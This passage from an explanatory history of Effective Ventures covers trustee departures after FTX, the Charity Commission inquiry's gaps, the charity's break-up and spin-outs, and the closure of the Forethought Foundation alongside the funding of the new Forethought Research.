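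Both FTX-linked trustees left while the inquiry was open, though the Commission did not order either to go. Beckstead stepped down from the two boards on 23 August 2023, as Rose and lincolnq (2023) announced in *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards*. MacAskill left EV UK's board on 21 September. The accounts that the auditors signed in August 2023 still list both men because they had been trustees throughout the year covered. Each said he left mainly because so much of the board's business now involved FTX that he could contribute little.

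A commenter on *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK* (2023) thought the resignation should have come earlier, given the serious conflicts of interest and poor judgement. It had taken ten months; MacAskill had planned to wait for new trustees, but recruitment was slow. Claire Zabel and Tasha McCauley, the last two trustees from the FTX period, announced their departure in February 2024. They had wanted to leave about a year earlier, according to *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*.

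### What the inquiry left out, and what the charity changed

The Commission did not mention the Forethought Foundation in its report. It did not ask whether EV UK had been wise to accept FTX's money or to let two trustees work for the donor, and it did not discuss the warnings of 2018 and 2019. EV US, which had received most of the money, was outside its jurisdiction. The Commission had set out to examine trustees' relationships with funders, but it did not discuss Open Philanthropy, EV UK's largest funder and Zabel's employer.

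EV UK presented the outcome as a vindication. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the finding of "no wrongdoing" and quoted the praise for its trustees, but did not mention the untrained board or the neglected financial policies. One reader of the announcement took a "slightly less rosy" view, and was frustrated that a movement founded partly on criticism of ineffective charities had lacked such basic controls at one of its main organisations. Someone replying for the charity agreed that the full report gave a more rounded picture, but said the charity was pleased with the conclusions and with its own improvements. Another reader summarised that the charity had fallen below the standard the Commission would expect in several areas, and had since fixed the problems to the regulator's satisfaction.

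Effective Ventures gave each charity a chief executive and hired a full-time legal team. In mid-2022 it had only one in-house lawyer, who had just started. New trustees had to declare gifts, investments and close relationships. The boards also began asking about conflicts at every vote and sending annual reminders, which would have covered the changes in Beckstead's and MacAskill's outside work. Projects had to keep minimum reserves, after some had spent money in 2022 that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. According to Robinson, Effective Ventures had made all the reforms the Commission mentioned without waiting for its recommendations.

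Effective Ventures also started checking the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000. Robinson doubted these checks would have exposed FTX, because the screening service relied mainly on existing legal investigations and reports of misconduct. He thought only an expert audit would have found the fraud. But the charities had also become more willing to refuse donors because of their character, even without evidence of a crime. Under that policy, the complaints from Alameda's former managers would at least have been relevant to the decision.

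## How Effective Ventures was broken up and the foundation closed

In November 2023, while the Charity Commission's inquiry was still open, EV UK's trustees decided to move every sponsored project into a new independent organisation and take on no new ones. They expected this to take one to two years, after which EV UK would probably wind down, in 2025 or later.

Zachary Robinson announced the plan to break up Effective Ventures the following month, in the same post as the FTX settlements. He presented the break-up as possible now that the charities considered their dealings with the FTX estate resolved. That order makes sense, because a charity facing a claim for millions could hardly start giving its money and property to new organisations.

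In explaining the break-up, Robinson said that Effective Ventures had made it easier for projects to start, but that many were now well established and would do better with structures designed around their own needs. He added that the events of the previous year had made the drawbacks of centralisation "much more salient". He did not list those drawbacks, but they included shared legal bills and lawyers' limits on what staff could say. He thought separate organisations would make the movement more resilient, and expected some friction while they learned to run themselves.

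Readers asked whether Effective Ventures would survive, and one complained that nobody had answered. Robinson said its eventual legal status was unclear, but he expected a minimal entity that would no longer sponsor multiple projects. The trustees said in the accounts to June 2023 that they expected EV UK to wind down.

### How a project left

A project leaving Effective Ventures first needed a new legal entity. Giving What We Can, for example, set up entities in Britain, the United States and Canada. Under British employment law, staff normally move with their work to the new employer on their existing terms. Other contracts don't transfer automatically, because the other party has to agree to the change. EV UK had to pass on restricted money with its conditions intact.

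The projects left over more than a year, according to the accounts that Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) published for the year to June 2024 and Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) published for the year after:

| Project | Work | Left EV UK |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Advice to large donors | 1 February 2024 |
| BlueDot Impact | Online courses | 29 February 2024 |
| Giving What We Can | Giving pledge and donation platform | 31 August 2024 |
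| Centre for the Governance of AI | AI policy research | 15 November 2024 |
| The new Forethought | Research on advanced AI | 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | Careers advice | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | Online fellowship for teenagers | 11 April 2025 |

Three months after 80,000 Hours left, EV UK still held £994,653 for it. EV UK also held a smaller sum for Forethought four months after that project left. EV UK granted £4.9 million to Giving What We Can's new British organisation in the year to June 2025, and its fund for donations made through the Giving What We Can platform fell from £6.3 million to under £65,000.

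The charity shrank quickly as a result. It employed an average of 109 people in the year to June 2024 and 68 the following year. It transferred the lease on one property during that second year and another soon afterwards, which helped cut its future rent commitments from £3.5 million to £55,261.

### The last fellowships and the turn to AI

The foundation kept working after FTX failed. In the year to June 2023 it promoted the paperback of *What We Owe The Future* and new translations in Sweden, Germany, Spain and Finland. It also put public figures in touch with the media to talk about effective altruism, and began research on the governance of AI. It planned to do more AI research and give more help to public figures the next year. Effective Ventures did not mention the fellowships in its account of either year.

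The Forethought Foundation last ran its own fellowship in 2022. When it introduced that year's fellows, it was inviting applications for a 2023 cohort, but by then the programme overlapped heavily with one at the Global Priorities Institute. Both brought together early-career researchers in the same field, and they shared an application process. The two organisations also awarded research prizes together, and in 2022 they gave the prize for best paper to Jeffrey Sanford Russell for "On two arguments for fanaticism". Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh a certain smaller one.

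The foundation and the Global Priorities Institute merged their programmes for 2023. The institute's *Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship* gives the dates as 12 June to 7 July 2023 and already calls the foundation's fellowship "former". The foundation was still due to pay stipends, though usually not to postdoctoral researchers, but the institute marked this "to be confirmed". This is the last fellowship known to have involved the foundation.

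Neither organisation gave a public reason for stopping. The overlap is enough to explain the merger, but not why the foundation ran nothing afterwards. The foundation's British fund was well in credit at the end of June 2023, so it probably did not stop for lack of money. A change of interests seems more likely. In the year to June 2024 the project did exploratory research on how to manage a possibly rapid transition to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and then adopted this as its "new central focus". It hired a new executive director and other staff and drafted a research agenda. Its remaining work on the book was to promote more translations.

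The institute has closed too, so the fellowship could not have continued there indefinitely.

### Closed in 2024, spun out in 2025

The Forethought Foundation closed in 2024. EV UK's accounts record Forethought completing its spin-out on 28 February 2025, but that entry refers to the new Forethought, not the foundation.

Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar began the new group in mid-2024. Dalton had previously led CEA, and Davidson had worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy. They used the old foundation's place inside EV UK to start operating. When the group launched publicly in March 2025, a reader asked whether the Forethought Foundation was still operating. A team member replied that in most relevant senses it was not, because they were a new team with a new project, and the foundation's fellowships and public presence had been wound down. The remaining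 continuity was "mainly legal/administrative". The founders had considered hundreds of other names but kept the old one because they liked none of the others better, and they apologised for the confusion.

EV UK instead described Forethought in its accounts as a single project that changed its focus, recruited a team and later left. In the 2025 accounts, months after the new group had taken over, it still described the purpose of the project's fund as promoting global priorities research.

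The founders had good grounds for calling their project new. Most of them had not founded the old foundation, and they had dropped its fellowships and its broad subject. But "mainly legal/administrative" understates the continuity between the two. MacAskill was central to both, and the foundation had been researching AI governance since at least the year to June 2023. No single date separates the two projects, and the foundation probably never formally closed, since it had no legal body to dissolve.

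The new group spent eight months inside EV UK from July 2024, during which it recruited three people and prepared several papers. The main one, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", covered the problems that could arise if AI sped up its own development and then technology in general. Others covered earlier international agreements as models for governing AI projects, and AI tools that might help people cope with rapid change.

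### A company instead of a charity

The new group's legal entity is Forethought Research. Companies House's *Company Overview for FORETHOUGHT RESEARCH (16156175)* lists its incorporation date as 30 December 2024, two months before the spin-out. It is a company limited by guarantee, as Forethought's *Privacy policy* (2025) also states, so it has no shareholders and its members promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails.

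Forethought Research has the same company form as EV UK but, unlike EV UK, is not a registered charity. Its operations director explained under a Forethought appeal in late 2025 that this was partly because of administrative costs, and that the group might become a charity later. Forethought Research has status equivalent to an American public charity, which makes it easy for American grant-makers to fund. At first this meant that donors in the United States could get tax relief but donors in Britain could not. Since 1 December 2025, British donors have been able to use Gift Aid by giving through Giving What We Can, another former Effective Ventures project.

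The choice also affects what outsiders can find out. Almost everything known about the old foundation's finances comes from EV UK's charity accounts. Forethought Research has to file company accounts, but it does not have to follow charity reporting rules, and the Charity Commission does not supervise it. Its first accounts, to the end of 2025, were due by 30 September 2026. Its first confirmation statement, a yearly check of a company's basic details, was due by 12 January 2026, and Companies House recorded it as overdue after that date.

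The company's directors legally govern it. Forethought's *About us* lists staff and affiliates but no board. Dalton's job title there is Director, which does not by itself show that he is a legal director of the company. The page lists MacAskill as a senior research fellow, so he has no management title at the new group.

### Who pays for the new Forethought

When it launched, the new Forethought had enough money from two unnamed wealthy donors to last until about March 2026. It wanted another $1–2 million, partly to depend less on them. One reader objected to the donors' anonymity, saying that AI was a field "rife with conflicts of interest". The team answered several questions in the same discussion but did not reply to the objection.

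The complaint has some merit. Forethought advises staff at leading AI companies, and its operations director said it was "very happy" to take donations from those companies' employees, while monitoring their share of the total. Without names, outsiders can't judge whether the donors have a stake in the companies the research is about, though wealthy people may have ordinary reasons for wanting privacy.

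The group has since found more supporters. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $103,000 for Forethought Research from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund suggests grants by combining panel members' estimates of how useful each extra dollar would be to each applicant. Forethought had already been awarded $40,000 of the total as an advance. The $103,000 was a small part of both the $34.3 million round and Forethought's income. In *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, an appeal on the funding site Manifund, Forethought reported raising $5.2 million in twelve months from private donors and institutions. That is more than EV UK recorded for the old foundation in the three years to June 2023.

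Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $2.4 million to keep the group running until June 2027 without expanding, or $3.9 million to expand as well. The budget for 2026 was $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million for about 16. Longview and Coefficient Giving had assessed the group and were recommending it to donors.

Coefficient endorsed Forethought, but without money from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's funds. According to Dalton, Good Ventures had recently confirmed that Forethought did not fit its "specific preferences", but he could not say why. The old foundation had received at least one grant directly from Open Philanthropy, so the new group was worse placed in this respect, although it was raising more overall.

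The AI researcher Neel Nanda made a grant from his Manifund budget, partly because large donors seemed unlikely to fill the funding gap. He said he hadn't engaged much with the group's work and was relying on people he respected. He also thought the group had enough money that his grant wasn't critical. In the autumn of 2026, another reader of the appeal asked what independently verifiable results would show that the research was working, "given the millions raised".

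It is unclear how much of the $3.9 million Forethought raised. Without new donations, its money would have lasted only until mid-December 2026. But in November 2026 it listed 14 team members, slightly more than the smaller budget had allowed for, which suggests it had not needed to cut back. It described itself as funded by private individuals.

### What remained of EV UK

CEA was the last large project left. EV UK held £6.2 million for it at the end of June 2025, more than for any other project. EA Funds was due to merge with CEA on 1 July 2025 instead of becoming independent. CEA already had a separate American body, Centre for Effective Altruism, Inc., which the Survival and Flourishing Fund named as the recipient of a grant it recommended for CEA in 2025. In January 2026 EV UK's trustees expected to finish the remaining spin-outs within the coming year but gave no date for CEA.

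EV UK also decided in March 2024 to close Wytham Abbey, which it had bought two years earlier. It put the building on the market that summer at the original purchase price, but valuers later advised a much lower one. The abbey sold for £6 million in November 2025, and the charity recorded a loss of £8.6 million in the building's value. The loss came out of a fund for the abbey, so it did not reduce the restricted money held for projects.

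EV UK had still not closed in July 2026, when the Charity Commission's *Charity overview EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION* showed it on the register with three trustees. By then the trustees had moved the expected wind-down from "2025 or beyond" to "2026 or beyond". They considered the charity's finances satisfactory but no longer prepared its accounts on the assumption that it would continue.
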